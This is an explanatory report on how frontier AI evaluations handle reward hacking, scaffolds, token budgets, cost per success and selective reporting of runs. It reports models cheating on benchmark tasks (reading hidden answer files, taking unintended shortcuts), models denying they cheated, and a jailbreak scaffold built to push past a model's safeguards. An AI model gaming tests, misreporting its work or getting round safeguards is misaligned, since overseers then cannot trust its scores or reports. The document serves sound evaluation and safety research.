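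CAISI's logs came from models released up to 2025, and later figures vary widely. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published rates ranging from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). These figures can't be compared directly with CAISI's because Gray Swan wrote 25 scenarios specifically to test for reward hacking and also counts cases in which an agent oversteps a boundary, such as deleting a file that another team is using.

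### Which attempts count as cheating

Under CAISI's definition, a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the task works in practice, and solves the task in a way that undermines the measurement. This is broader than METR's definition because the model needn't have broken a stated rule. NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, adds that the definition doesn't depend on whether the model understood what the evaluator wanted. CAISI's definition is also narrower in one way, because a model that breaks a rule without undermining the measurement hasn't cheated.

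CAISI's instructions for CVE-Bench led to such a case. They limited models to the information and files provided, although CAISI thought it reasonable for a model to download the target's source code, as human researchers often do. A model that improved its result this way would be cheating under METR's definition, because the task forbade it, but not under CAISI's. CAISI rewrote the rule to allow the download and added one requiring models to use the specified flaw.

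METR believes that cheating rates can depend on the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks, as well as on the model's own tendencies. Two careful evaluators could therefore get different time horizons for the same model on the same tasks under METR's standard method, because one had banned internet searches and the other had not mentioned them. GPT-5.6 Sol's high cheating rate describes the model as prompted by METR, and the published result doesn't show how much lower the rate would have been under clearer rules.

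### Matching the treatment to the claim

As with refusals, each treatment depends on an assumption about how many of the cheating attempts would have succeeded if the model had done the task properly.

The standard method suits claims about useful work. A laboratory that asks a model to speed up its training code gains nothing from a solution that passes the test without making the code faster, and may lose time finding this out. For claims about the most a model can do, the method gives a lower limit, because a model may take a shortcut on a task that it could have solved honestly with more effort. A developer deciding whether a model is below a danger threshold shouldn't treat this lower limit as the best estimate.

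Counting cheating attempts as successes gives an upper limit on honest performance. It can also be appropriate when a real attacker could use the same shortcut. In one CVE-Bench task, a model had to take a server offline through a particular software flaw, but instead overwhelmed the server with data. This doesn't show that the model can exploit that kind of flaw, but it would work for an attacker who only wanted the server offline, provided that real servers are as easy to overwhelm as the test server was. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a model that reads the answer from a hidden file, because real targets have no such file.

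Discarding cheating attempts is reasonable when they are rare and scattered. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests doing so in that case, and having an AI judge mark them as failures if rule-breaking is common and affects many tasks. At Cybench's 0.3% cheating rate, it barely matters whether attempts are discarded or marked as failures. For GPT-5.6 Sol, discarding attempts removed whole tasks, and these were the long tasks that METR needed most.

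The standard method also distorts comparisons between models, because a model that cheats often gets a lower score than an equally skilled model that rarely cheats. CAISI warns that an evaluation can end up measuring both how capable models are and how readily they ignore or exploit unclear rules.

Closing the loophole and rerunning the affected tasks is better than any of the three treatments. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations offline and limits internet access on cyber tasks to software installation and a list of approved sites. However, a model without internet access may do worse than an attacker who has it. If evaluators lack time for new runs before a release, they can report a range from the standard score to the score with cheating counted as success, and say that the true value could be anywhere within it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the range runs from 11 hours to over 270, so the test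 alone isn't enough to determine whether the model is safe.

### METR's later reports

METR's reports from the following autumn drew on a different mix of evidence. For its September 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, METR had ten business days of access and used five tasks. One was a constrained version of a public competition to speed up the training of a small language model, and another tested conceptual reasoning. METR wanted to know whether AI was dramatically accelerating research at Anthropic. It did not try to assess the model's alignment, so a tendency to cheat matters to that report mainly because it could make the scores unreliable.

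In November, METR judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. It relied mainly on the training competition and on information from Anthropic, including an interview with a researcher. With so few tasks, evaluators can read every attempt closely, which makes cheating easier to catch. But one missed shortcut could account for much of the finding, whereas in a suite of 228 tasks it would usually have a small effect.

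METR has not abandoned the time horizon. Its capability update of November 20, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes a section of robustness checks and an appendix of diagnostics for the time horizon. In the full title, METR also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

### Records for rescoring

A reader who disagrees with an evaluator's treatment of cheating should be able to apply another one. That takes four records.

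The evaluator should publish its definition of cheating, along with the exact rules the model received and a few borderline cases that did and didn't count. Without the rules, a reader can't tell whether the model defied an instruction or did something nobody had forbidden. CAISI allowed internet access when it ran SWE-bench Verified, and it had to read other evaluators' transcripts to learn that they had not.

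Readers also need the detection method and its error rate. METR flags suspicious attempts with AI models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then review them, but its description gives no error rate. CAISI confirmed every successful case by hand, which guards against false alarms, but it acknowledges that its tool may have missed cases, so its rates are minimums. Asking the model whether it cheated would not reliably find the missed cases. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models UK AISI tested on cyber tasks cheated, and most would not admit it.

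Overlooking a few cheating attempts on long tasks can substantially raise a model's estimated time horizon. If reviewers in the invented example missed the cheating on one of the ten 16-hour tasks, six false successes would enter the fit, and M's horizon under the standard method would rise from 1.8 to 2.6 hours. CAISI reduced such errors by giving its AI reviewers the intended solution to each task and combining the verdicts of several models. It also stored the labels from human review so that it could check later versions of the tool against them.

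The third record is a verdict for each attempt. Each line could give the task number, how long the task takes a human, the grader's result, whether the reviewers found cheating, and, if so, what kind it was and whether it worked. The record can leave out how the model cheated, which matters because a public description of a loophole might help the next model find it. Transcripts are even more useful when they can be made public. The SWE-bench project publishes the logs behind its leaderboard, so when users discovered a loophole in the test, outsiders could check how much it had affected earlier results.

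Finally, the evaluator should report the result under every treatment of cheating attempts, each with its interval and the number of tasks that have no attempts left. METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol gives three estimates and two intervals, which show that the headline figure depends on the scoring rule. It doesn't give the number of cheating attempts or list the tasks that lost all their data. With those, a reader could work out whether the 71-hour estimate came from a broad set of tasks or from the few that still had data.

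## Scaffolds and token budgets: CORE-Bench and the UK cyber ranges

METR could rescore GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts under three different rules because it had recorded them. Rescoring cannot correct for a weak scaffold or a small token budget, because the successes that a better setup would have produced never happened. The evaluator has to run the test again, or at least record enough for readers to judge how much better the model might have done.

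### Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench tests whether an AI agent can reproduce published research. The agent receives the code and data behind a paper in computer science, medicine or social science. At the hardest level it has to install the software, run the code and answer questions about the results. CORE-Bench has the same parts as a hacking test, although its tasks are not dangerous: a model, a scaffold, a set of tasks and an automatic grader.

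The test is part of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project led by researchers at Princeton University. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) reported 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000 in total. The researchers published all the logs. They built the leaderboard partly because evaluators seldom tested different models with the same scaffold. For CORE-Bench, they used a scaffold called CORE-Agent.

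In late November 2025, HAL published a score of 42% for Claude Opus 4.5 with CORE-Agent. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (Kapoor, 2025) reports that, about a week later, the researcher Nicholas Carlini told the team the model did far better with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold. Kapoor's team spent three days checking this and confirmed a score of 78%. Carlini had also found errors in the grading, and correcting them raised the score to 95%.

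The percentages on the leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, correspond to whole tasks:

| Scaffold | Original grading | Corrected grading |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | 19 of 45 (42.2%) | unknown, but between 19 and 27 of 44 (43–61%) |
| Claude Code | 35 of 45 (77.8%) | 42 of 44 (95.5%) |

The grading errors came from accepting only answers within a 95% prediction interval calculated from three manual runs of each task. With three runs, the interval extends about five standard deviations either side of the average, which is generous when the results vary. But when all three runs gave exactly the same number, the standard deviation was zero, so the interval had no width and the grader rejected answers that differed only in a distant decimal place. Other tasks had ambiguous questions. These faults affected eight tasks, and the team removed a ninth because its dataset was no longer online.

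The new scaffold came first and added 35.6 points, about two thirds of the total gain, and the corrected grading then added 17.7. The split depends on that order, because Kapoor gives a corrected score only for Claude Code. CORE-Agent's corrected score would be 43% if none of its rejected answers deserved credit, which would put the scaffolds 52 points apart, and 61% if all eight affected tasks deserved it, which would put them 34 points apart. The scaffold accounts for most of the change in either case. Kapoor thinks that many grading errors appear only once agents are good enough to give correct answers in unexpected forms, so CORE-Agent's true score is probably closer to 43%.

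Adding eight tasks to 35 gives 43, but the corrected score implies 42. The original grader may already have accepted one of the eight answers, but a reader would need a task-by-task list of old and new verdicts to confirm this.

Several records made it possible to separate the two effects. Carlini supplied the code of the new scaffold, so HAL could rerun it. HAL had kept the agent's answers, so people could compare them with the papers. HAL also knew its exact grading rule and could change it without changing the scaffold.

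### Was CORE-Agent simply a bad scaffold?

Opus 4.5 made one attempt at each task with each scaffold. A difference of 16 tasks out of 45 is still too large to be luck: it is about 3.7 standard errors, treating the tasks as a random sample. Kapoor also gives original-grading scores for three other models:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
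| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

The older Opus 4.1 beat Opus 4.5 by nine points with CORE-Agent but lost by 36 with Claude Code. Opus 4.1's nine-point drop when switched to Claude Code amounts to only four tasks and could easily be chance, but the reversal between the two models is too big to be chance. If this had been a test of hacking skill, an evaluator using only CORE-Agent would have concluded that the newer model was no more dangerous than its predecessor.

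Testing Opus 4.5 cost $87 with Claude Code and $169 with CORE-Agent, so more spending doesn't explain the gain. Kapoor says the team doesn't know the cause, but he suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weak models and hindered strong ones.

METR got a different result in February 2026, when it measured the time horizons of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 (*Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex*). Neither Claude Code nor Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, outperformed METR's usual scaffolds, which included the simple ReAct loop. So a developer's own scaffold isn't always better, and part of the CORE-Bench gap may be due to weaknesses in HAL's scaffolds. Opus 4.5 scored even lower on CORE-Bench, 33%, with HAL's general-purpose scaffold, which is built on the same software library as CORE-Agent.

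Kapoor and colleagues found on a web-navigation test that Claude models did better with one scaffold and OpenAI models with another. Evaluators therefore can't correct for a weak scaffold by adding a fixed amount to every score. Testing every model with the same scaffold also doesn't necessarily give each one an equal chance.

### The Last Ones

A model with a good scaffold can still fail because it runs out of tokens. UK AISI studied this with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Linus Folkerts and colleagues (2026) described the ranges, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reused some of the data.

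One range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a corporate network. To steal data from a protected internal database, the model must explore the network, break into machines, steal passwords and move between hosts. The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The models worked in a ReAct scaffold with Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with hacking tools, and could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

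No model can fit 100 million tokens in its context window, so the scaffold used compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the work with a summary so that the model can continue. A large budget is of little use without something like this. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on the company's own cyber ranges when the scaffold compacted the history. A report that gives only the token limit can therefore overstate how much room the model had.

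According to OpenAI's summary of UK AISI's results, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. A 59% relative gain would take a model from ten steps to about 16. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps at 100 million tokens. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to complete the whole attack, in three of ten attempts. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten.

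No model completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens, so ten attempts of 10 million tokens each would all have failed, although together they use as many tokens as one attempt of 100 million. An evaluator needs to record the token limit per attempt as well as the total.

The number of attempts also changed along the curve for some models. UK AISI ran Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ten times each up to the full 100 million tokens. For three older models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, its average covered 15 attempts up to 10 million tokens but five beyond that. Suppose the 15 attempts averaged eight steps at 10 million tokens, while the five longer ones averaged ten steps at that point and 12 at the end. The curve would show a 50% gain, from eight steps to 12, although the five longer attempts improved by only 20%. Readers can check for this if they have each attempt's progress.

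### Why a score on a rising curve is a lower bound

McFadyen and colleagues calculate the score at every budget from the same attempts. For tasks that a model either solves or doesn't:

S(t) = (attempts that succeeded within t tokens) / (all attempts)

An attempt that has succeeded by 10 million tokens still counts as a success at 100 million, so S(t) never falls as t grows. The score at the evaluator's limit is therefore a lower bound on what the model would have scored in those attempts with more tokens. If the curve was still rising at the limit, a larger budget would probably have raised the score.

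To decide whether a curve is still rising, McFadyen and colleagues look at the last doubling of the budget:

slope = [S(limit) − S(limit / 2)] / log₁₀(2)

The slope is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and anything below one point counts as levelling off. If a model scores 40% at 50 million tokens and 43% at 100 million, the slope is 3 / log₁₀(2), or about ten points, so an evaluator who stopped at 100 million stopped well before the curve flattened.

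On the separate suite of 71 hacking exercises, the curves of all ten models were still rising at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five were still rising at 100 million, while Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low score and the newer version of Mythos Preview at a high one. These classifications depend on very few completed steps. Five attempts at 32 steps give a model 160 chances to complete a step, so one extra step in one attempt adds 0.6 points to the score and 2.1 to the slope. A model had levelled off only if it completed no further steps in any of its five attempts during the last 50 million tokens.

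The slope can matter a great deal near a threshold. The invented model M scored 23% with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. If its score had risen by five points over the last doubling of the budget and kept rising at that rate, M would pass the developer's 40% line at about 26 million tokens. That projection is rough, but *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which UK AISI wrote with the security company Irregular, reports a similar pattern in UK AISI's hacking exercises, where each doubling of the budget added about the same amount to the success rate. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

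The lower bound holds only if somebody can recognise a success when it happens. A hacker can usually see that an attack worked, but a model answering an exam question may find the right answer and then abandon it. McFadyen and colleagues found that counting only a model's first or last answer lowered its score on most of their tests. The bound also covers only the simulated task. UK AISI's ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model might do worse on a real network whatever its token budget. With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%.

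More tokens don't help on every task. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, raising the limit from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added 0.3 points. Nearly doubling an already large budget on the programming test SWE-Bench Pro also added 0.3. Kapoor and colleagues found that a higher reasoning effort setting failed to improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. Kirgis (2025) estimated in *A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs* that five extra steps raised an agent's chance of success by only 3%. The findings needn't conflict, because five steps is a tiny increase compared with UK AISI's tenfold one, and the HAL models were older. UK AISI suggests that tokens help most when a model can check its own work, such as by running code or testing an exploit.

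### When a low budget is the right choice

UK AISI still uses a limit of 2.5 million tokens to track progress over time, because it tested earlier models at that limit and because the newest models succeed too often without the limit for UK AISI to calculate a time horizon for them. It acknowledges that the limit understates what models can do.

A low token budget can understate capability by a large margin. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures time horizons at an 80% success rate, rather than METR's 50%. For the most capable recent models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the time horizon from roughly two hours to 14. For models released over the previous year, the trend was also about 60% steeper at the higher budget, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. A fixed low budget therefore keeps a comparison consistent but can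 still make progress look slower than it is.

Readers can't allow for any of this unless evaluators publish the budget, and most don't. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 model reports, benchmark papers and leaderboards covering the five non-cyber tests in their study. They found no stated token limit in 42 of them (69%), no time limit in 47, and no number of attempts per task in 34.

### What a success costs

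A success rate says little about danger unless the reader also knows the price of trying. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes reporting the expected cost per success:

expected cost per success = total cost of all attempts / number of successes

In one of Irregular's challenges, a model had to exploit a badly used encryption method. Each attempt cost $3.81 on average, and 1.7% succeeded. Despite the low success rate, the expected cost per success was $3.81 / 0.017, or about $224, which many criminals could afford.

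An attacker might need to spend more than the average. At a 1.7% success rate, there is a 36% chance that 59 attempts, costing about $225, all fail. A 95% chance of at least one success would take 175 attempts and about $670. The estimate is also imprecise when successes are rare. If the 1.7% came from one success in 60 attempts, the true cost per success could plausibly be anywhere from about $43 to $9,000. Evaluators should therefore publish the number of attempts and successes along with the cost.

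The cost per success also depends on when the evaluator stops an attempt. Suppose M makes 100 attempts at one hard exercise, each with a limit of 50 million tokens, at $0.20 per million tokens. For simplicity, each success in the table comes just as M reaches one of the limits.

| Token limit per attempt | Successes in 100 attempts | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 1 | $100 | $100 |
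| 10 million | 5 | $199 | $40 |
| 25 million | 20 | $484 | $24 |
| 50 million | 25 | $884 | $35 |

A sensible attacker would stop each attempt at 25 million tokens, because most attempts still running by then are stuck. UK AISI and Irregular also found that, on their difficult tasks, the number of tokens used per success fell as the budget grew, then rose again. An evaluator who stopped at 5 million tokens would have reported a 1% success rate and overestimated the tokens needed per success by a factor of four.

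All four rows come from the same 100 attempts. The evaluator needs only a log of how many tokens M had used at each success. The calculation is approximate if M knew its token limit, since it might have worked faster under a tighter one.

The formula can't be used when a model never succeeds. Irregular asks evaluators to state how much they spent before stopping, including the cost of any human help, because a task still unsolved after $10,000 of attempts is very different from one abandoned after $2. If $10,000 pays for 1,000 attempts at $10 each and all of them fail, the success rate is probably below 0.3% and the cost per success above about $3,300.

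Irregular points out that cost matters less when failure has consequences. An intruder who attacks a well-guarded target may get only one chance before the defenders notice, so the success rate per attempt is a better guide. Prices also fall, so evaluators should report tokens as well as dollars. Mythos Preview's three successes on The Last Ones took at most 333 million tokens each, which readers can convert to dollars at current prices.

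### OpenAI's three kinds of claim

CORE-Agent's 42% wasn't a mistake if the aim was to compare models under one fixed setup. It was badly wrong as an estimate of the most that Opus 4.5 could do. OpenAI's guidance of May 2026 deals with this by matching the scaffold, and the evidence an evaluator should report, to the claim:

| Claim | Scaffold and budget | Evidence to report |
|---|---|---|
| Strong elicitation: the model can do this kind of task when evaluators try to get its best performance | The best setup that a capable user could reasonably be expected to use | Scaffold and tools; advice followed on elicitation; tokens, cost and time; why the setup is a fair test of the claim |
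| Controlled comparison: one model does better than another under the same conditions | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with one shared scaffold or a fixed set chosen beforehand | All the shared conditions; cost and token use; known limitations |
| Safeguard robustness: the safeguards withstand the attack in question | A setup that produces the strongest credible attack by the relevant kind of attacker | Behavior and safeguards tested; attack strategy; scaffold; budget or effort |

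Choosing a fixed set of scaffolds beforehand would have helped HAL. If it had run both CORE-Agent and Claude Code and reported each model's better result, the four Claude models would have scored 47%, 51%, 62% and 78%, in order of release.

For safeguards, OpenAI cites UK AISI's tests of GPT-5.5, in which experts found a jailbreak (a way of getting a model past its safeguards) that worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex to build a scaffold that reapplied the jailbreak at every turn, even after the safeguards had blocked a request. Typing the requests by hand would have tested the safeguards only against a weaker attacker.

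The evaluators test OpenAI's models, so the company's advice deserves some scrutiny. Much of it runs against OpenAI's interest in low danger scores. OpenAI calls avoidable under-elicitation "a measurement failure" and wants evaluators to describe a score that is still rising as a lower bound. Other parts suit the company better. It warns that giving safeguard testers too much budget could exaggerate a problem. That is true, but a developer could use the same argument against any successful attack that needed a large budget.

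OpenAI also asks evaluators to run at least a baseline with Codex when they test its models, and suggests Codex as a shared scaffold for comparing coding agents. The baseline is reasonable because many users work through Codex. But using Codex as the shared scaffold could favour OpenAI's models, much as Claude Code may have favoured Anthropic's newer ones. An evaluator could use a fixed set of scaffolds that includes Codex and one that no developer of the tested models controls.

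### Recording the effort

The scaffold and the budget of the final test are the end of a search, and outsiders need to see how far the search went. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* asks its researchers to start from a suitable baseline, run a pilot study and share negative results as well as positive ones. An elicitation log can do this in a few lines. Suppose M's evaluator tries five setups on a set of tuning tasks, kept apart from the tasks that count, with 100 attempts for each setup:

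| Setup | Staff hours | Tokens used | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple loop, limit of 2.5 million tokens | 6 | 220 million | 15% | Baseline |
| Repaired a broken reverse-engineering tool | 4 | 230 million | 19% | Kept |
| Told M to keep trying and to check its work | 8 | 225 million | 23% | Kept |
| Added a second model to review M's plans | 30 | 240 million | 22% | Dropped |
| Added compaction, limit of 10 million tokens | 12 | 900 million | 33% | Kept |

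The scores, in order, form an elicitation curve, which shows how performance changed as the evaluator put in more work. The curve was still rising steeply at the end, so M's final score is very likely a lower bound on its capability. With 100 attempts per setup, the steps from 15% to 19% to 23% could each be luck, but the last jump of 10 or 11 points is less likely to be.

Staff hours are a poor measure by themselves. Half of the 60 hours of elicitation went into an idea that didn't work, and four hours spent repairing a tool may have been worth as much as eight spent on the instructions. The list of setups shows what the evaluator tried and, just as usefully, what it didn't. Here nobody tried further training or a different scaffold.

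The log must also include the evaluator's reason for stopping. Stopping because the model's release date arrived and stopping because no ideas were left support different conclusions from the same scores, and an evaluator can also stop early to keep a score low. In an early set of guidelines, METR (2024) proposed a stopping rule. Evaluators sort failures into three groups: spurious ones that they can easily fix, such as a refusal or a tool that crashes; real ones with no obvious remedy; and ones whose remedy might cause trouble on other tasks. They keep working on the tuning tasks until they have dealt with every spurious failure and addressed either all the other major causes of failure or, if new causes keep appearing, the top five.

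METR described these guidelines as informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation with them. The rule still has an advantage over a fixed number of hours, because an outsider can check it by reading the failed transcripts and judging whether each failure is of a type the evaluator had tried to fix.

### Can any amount of effort prove a ceiling?

No matter how long the log is, someone may find a better setup the next day. On CORE-Bench, HAL could have spent months adjusting CORE-Agent's prompts, watched the scores level off and concluded that Opus 4.5 had reached its limit, when a different scaffold would have nearly doubled the score. A flat elicitation curve may only mean that one team has run out of ideas. A token curve can also flatten because the scaffold is poor. McFadyen and colleagues tested only a simple ReAct scaffold and present their results as a conservative lower bound.

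The objection is correct, but the records are still useful because a developer has to decide whether particular kinds of attacker could do serious harm, and an attacker's resources are finite. If the concern is a criminal group with three months and $100,000, a reader can see that 60 staff hours and a few hundred dollars' worth of tokens fall far short of what the group could put in. The same effort may be more than an amateur could manage in a weekend. A hostile government could outspend any evaluator, so a low score should be much less reassuring about that threat.

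An evaluator can also measure how far its elicitation tends to fall short. Under METR's guidelines, evaluators should declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and ideally have another team try. If a second team with different ideas raises M's score from 33% to 35%, the declaration looks sound, but if the score reaches 60%, the first team's methods need work. After enough such checks, an evaluator could set a margin based on its past shortfalls. For example, if later teams had raised its scores by up to 18 points, a developer with a threshold of 40% might apply the stricter safeguards from 22% upwards.

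Such a margin relies on past results, and a new scaffold or training method could produce a larger jump than any before. Falling prices also put bigger budgets within an attacker's reach, so the evaluator would need to repeat the test from time to time. UK AISI is working on ways to forecast high-budget scores from lower-budget attempts, and on "minimum informative budgets", found by checking whether extra tokens still let a model solve harder tasks.

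## Unreported and aborted runs: Chatbot Arena and preregistration

A five-line elicitation log is reassuring only if M's evaluator tried just five setups. If the evaluator tried 20 and listed five, or ran the final test several times and kept one result, the reader sees only a selection and doesn't know it. In 2025, researchers argued publicly with the operators of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, about how much this kind of selection can change a score.

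### Meta's 27 private variants

Chatbot Arena converts votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which works much like chess ratings. On the usual scale, a model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of their matches. Developers can enter unreleased models under anonymous names, and the site publishes scores only for publicly available models.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues (2025) randomly sampled matches from January to March 2025 and traced the anonymous models in them to their developers. They counted 27 from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and ten from Google. Meta had another 16 on the site's leaderboard for vision models, for a total of 43. Reka, a small startup, had one, and academic laboratories had none. According to the paper's conference abstract, Meta tested the 27 variants and then made one model public, which ranked second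 on the leaderboard.

Singh and colleagues could not see the private variants' scores, so they could not calculate how much Meta gained. Instead, they estimated the possible gain with a simulation and a small experiment. The paper's summary of findings puts the simulated gain at about 100 points for ten variants, but the main text puts it at about 50 points for 20. These figures can't both be right, because testing more variants can't reduce the expected maximum.

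In the experiment, two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

The site's operators replied in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gap between the identical copies was ordinary noise, because the copies' confidence intervals overlapped. By their analysis, testing 50 variants adds only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the advantage fades as new votes arrive. They also denied favouring large companies, saying that their policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could enter as many variants as the site had capacity for, and that they had helped Cohere test nine. Still, they promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants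 in parallel, they would mark its model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 more votes.

### How much the best of K runs adds

A simple formula helps to sort out these figures. Suppose an evaluator makes K runs whose scores vary normally around the same average, with a standard deviation of σ. If the evaluator reports only the highest score, it will on average be too high by:

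inflation = m(K) × σ

Here m(K) is the expected maximum of K independent draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). With two draws, the higher one equals their average plus half the gap between them. The expected average is 0 and the expected gap is 2/√π, so m(2) = 1/√π, or about 0.56.

For larger K, let Φ(z) be the chance that one draw is below z, and φ(z) its density. All K draws are below z with probability Φ(z)^K. Differentiating gives the density of the maximum, and hence its average:

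m(K) = ∫ z × K × φ(z) × Φ(z)^(K − 1) dz

The integral covers all values of z, and a computer can evaluate it easily. The last column is based on the assumption that runs vary with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points.

| Runs (K) | m(K) | Inflation if σ = 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6.2 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 7.5 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 8.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 9.0 |

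Most of the inflation comes from the first few runs. An evaluator who hides nine runs gains about six points, and hiding another 17 adds less than two.

In the April 2026 version of the TEE paper, Messing applies this formula to Meta's 27 variants and says they would produce roughly 40% more inflation than ten. The correct figure is about 30%, since m(27) / m(10) = 2.00 / 1.54 = 1.30. Messing's value for m(27), about 1.95, gives only 27%.

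The same paper simulates averaging as a defence against inflated best scores. With ten configurations, one grader and one prompt, the best score was too high by 0.26 on a scale from 1 to 5. Averaging over three graders cut the inflation by 30%, while averaging over eight prompts with a single grader cut it by only 12%, because most of the exploitable variation came from graders. Averaging over five prompts and three graders cut it by 46%. More than half the inflation remained, so it is still necessary to know how many runs there were.

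σ should include only variation between runs. If all ten runs use the same unusually easy tasks, every score is too high, but choosing among the runs doesn't increase that error.

### Who was right about the Arena?

Dividing each claimed gain by m(K) gives the standard deviation it implies. LMArena's gain of 11 points for 50 variants implies a standard deviation of about 5 points. In the simulation, the gain of 100 points for ten variants implies about 65, and the gain of 50 points for 20 variants implies about 27. The identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B had 95% intervals of about ±21 points, so random variation in the votes gave each score a standard deviation of about 11. With that standard deviation, the best of 27 identical models would gain about 21 points, which is more than LMArena's estimate but far less than the simulation's 50 or 100.

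Gains of 50 or 100 points therefore require variants that really differ in quality. LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, makes this objection to the simulation and adds that a benchmark is supposed to help developers find their best model. If real differences between variants have a standard deviation of 25 points and differences due to luck have a standard deviation of 5, the highest-scoring of 27 variants will score about 51 points above the average, but only about two of those points will be due to luck.

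That defence holds only if the developer releases the model that earned the score. The Decoder reports that Meta later acknowledged using a version of Llama 4 optimised for the benchmark. The unoptimised "Maverick" model did significantly worse when Meta submitted it. Voters may really have preferred the optimised version, but its score was a poor predictor of the unoptimised model's performance.

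LMArena's point about new votes is also weaker than it sounds. If a score is roughly an average over votes, adding 2,000 fresh votes to 3,000 selected votes with an 11-point advantage would still leave an advantage of nearly seven points. Using only the fresh votes would remove it. Most dangerous capability evaluations get no new data after publication, so the selected score stands unless someone reruns the test.

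### When a low score is the goal

A developer on Chatbot Arena wants a high score, but a developer who needs to show that a model is below a danger threshold may want a low one. By the same arithmetic, the lowest of K runs is on average m(K) × σ below the mean.

Suppose M would average 43% over many runs, with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the developer's threshold is 40%. A single run has a 23% chance of scoring below the threshold. With ten runs, there is a 92% chance that at least one scores below it, and the lowest score would be 36.8% on average. The developer could publish only the lowest-scoring run, and its transcripts, settings and grader verdicts would all be genuine.

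Stopping elicitation early is even easier, because it leaves no high score to hide. M scored 23% with the third setup in its elicitation log and 33% with the fifth. A developer that stopped at the third could truthfully say it had reported every run. UK AISI's work on token budgets shows how much an honest evaluator can underestimate a model by stopping too soon, so an auditor can't tell from a low score alone whether a developer stopped early on purpose.

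This is only a possibility. Barnett and Thiergart warn about weak elicitation but don't name a developer that has exploited it. In *PREP-Eval* (2026), a proposed protocol for AI evaluations, Carro, Burnell and colleagues note that recent model reports contain very little information about whether the developer ran other tests and left them out. They warn that this could make a model look safer than it is, but give no example of a developer hiding a high danger score. Their closest precedent is medicine, where drug developers frequently buried or minimised evidence of side effects. Meta's case shows that a developer can test many variants in private and publish one, but Meta's incentive was to get a high score.

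Barnett and Thiergart would put the burden of proof on the developer. Regulation would require the developer to justify in writing its assumption that elicitation was adequate, and outside experts would review the justification. The experts would need a list of all the runs to review it properly.

### Which aborted runs can an evaluator drop?

Some runs go unreported because they never finished. Leaving them out is harmless if the reason for stopping was unrelated to how well the model was doing or would have done. Otherwise the remaining runs are a biased sample.

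| Why the run ended | Can the evaluator leave it out? | What a reader should check |
|---|---|---|
| Crash of the test system | Yes, unless the model's actions caused it | Whether crashes cluster on certain tasks or follow a successful exploit |
| Timeout | Usually not, because slow attempts differ from fast ones | The time limit, when the evaluator set it, and which tasks remained |
| Provider error | Yes for a general outage; no if a content filter blocked the model | Error codes and the last message before each error |
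| Debugging run | Yes, if the evaluator gave it that label before it started | When the evaluator added the label |
| Someone stopped it after seeing results | No | The score at that moment, who stopped it and why |

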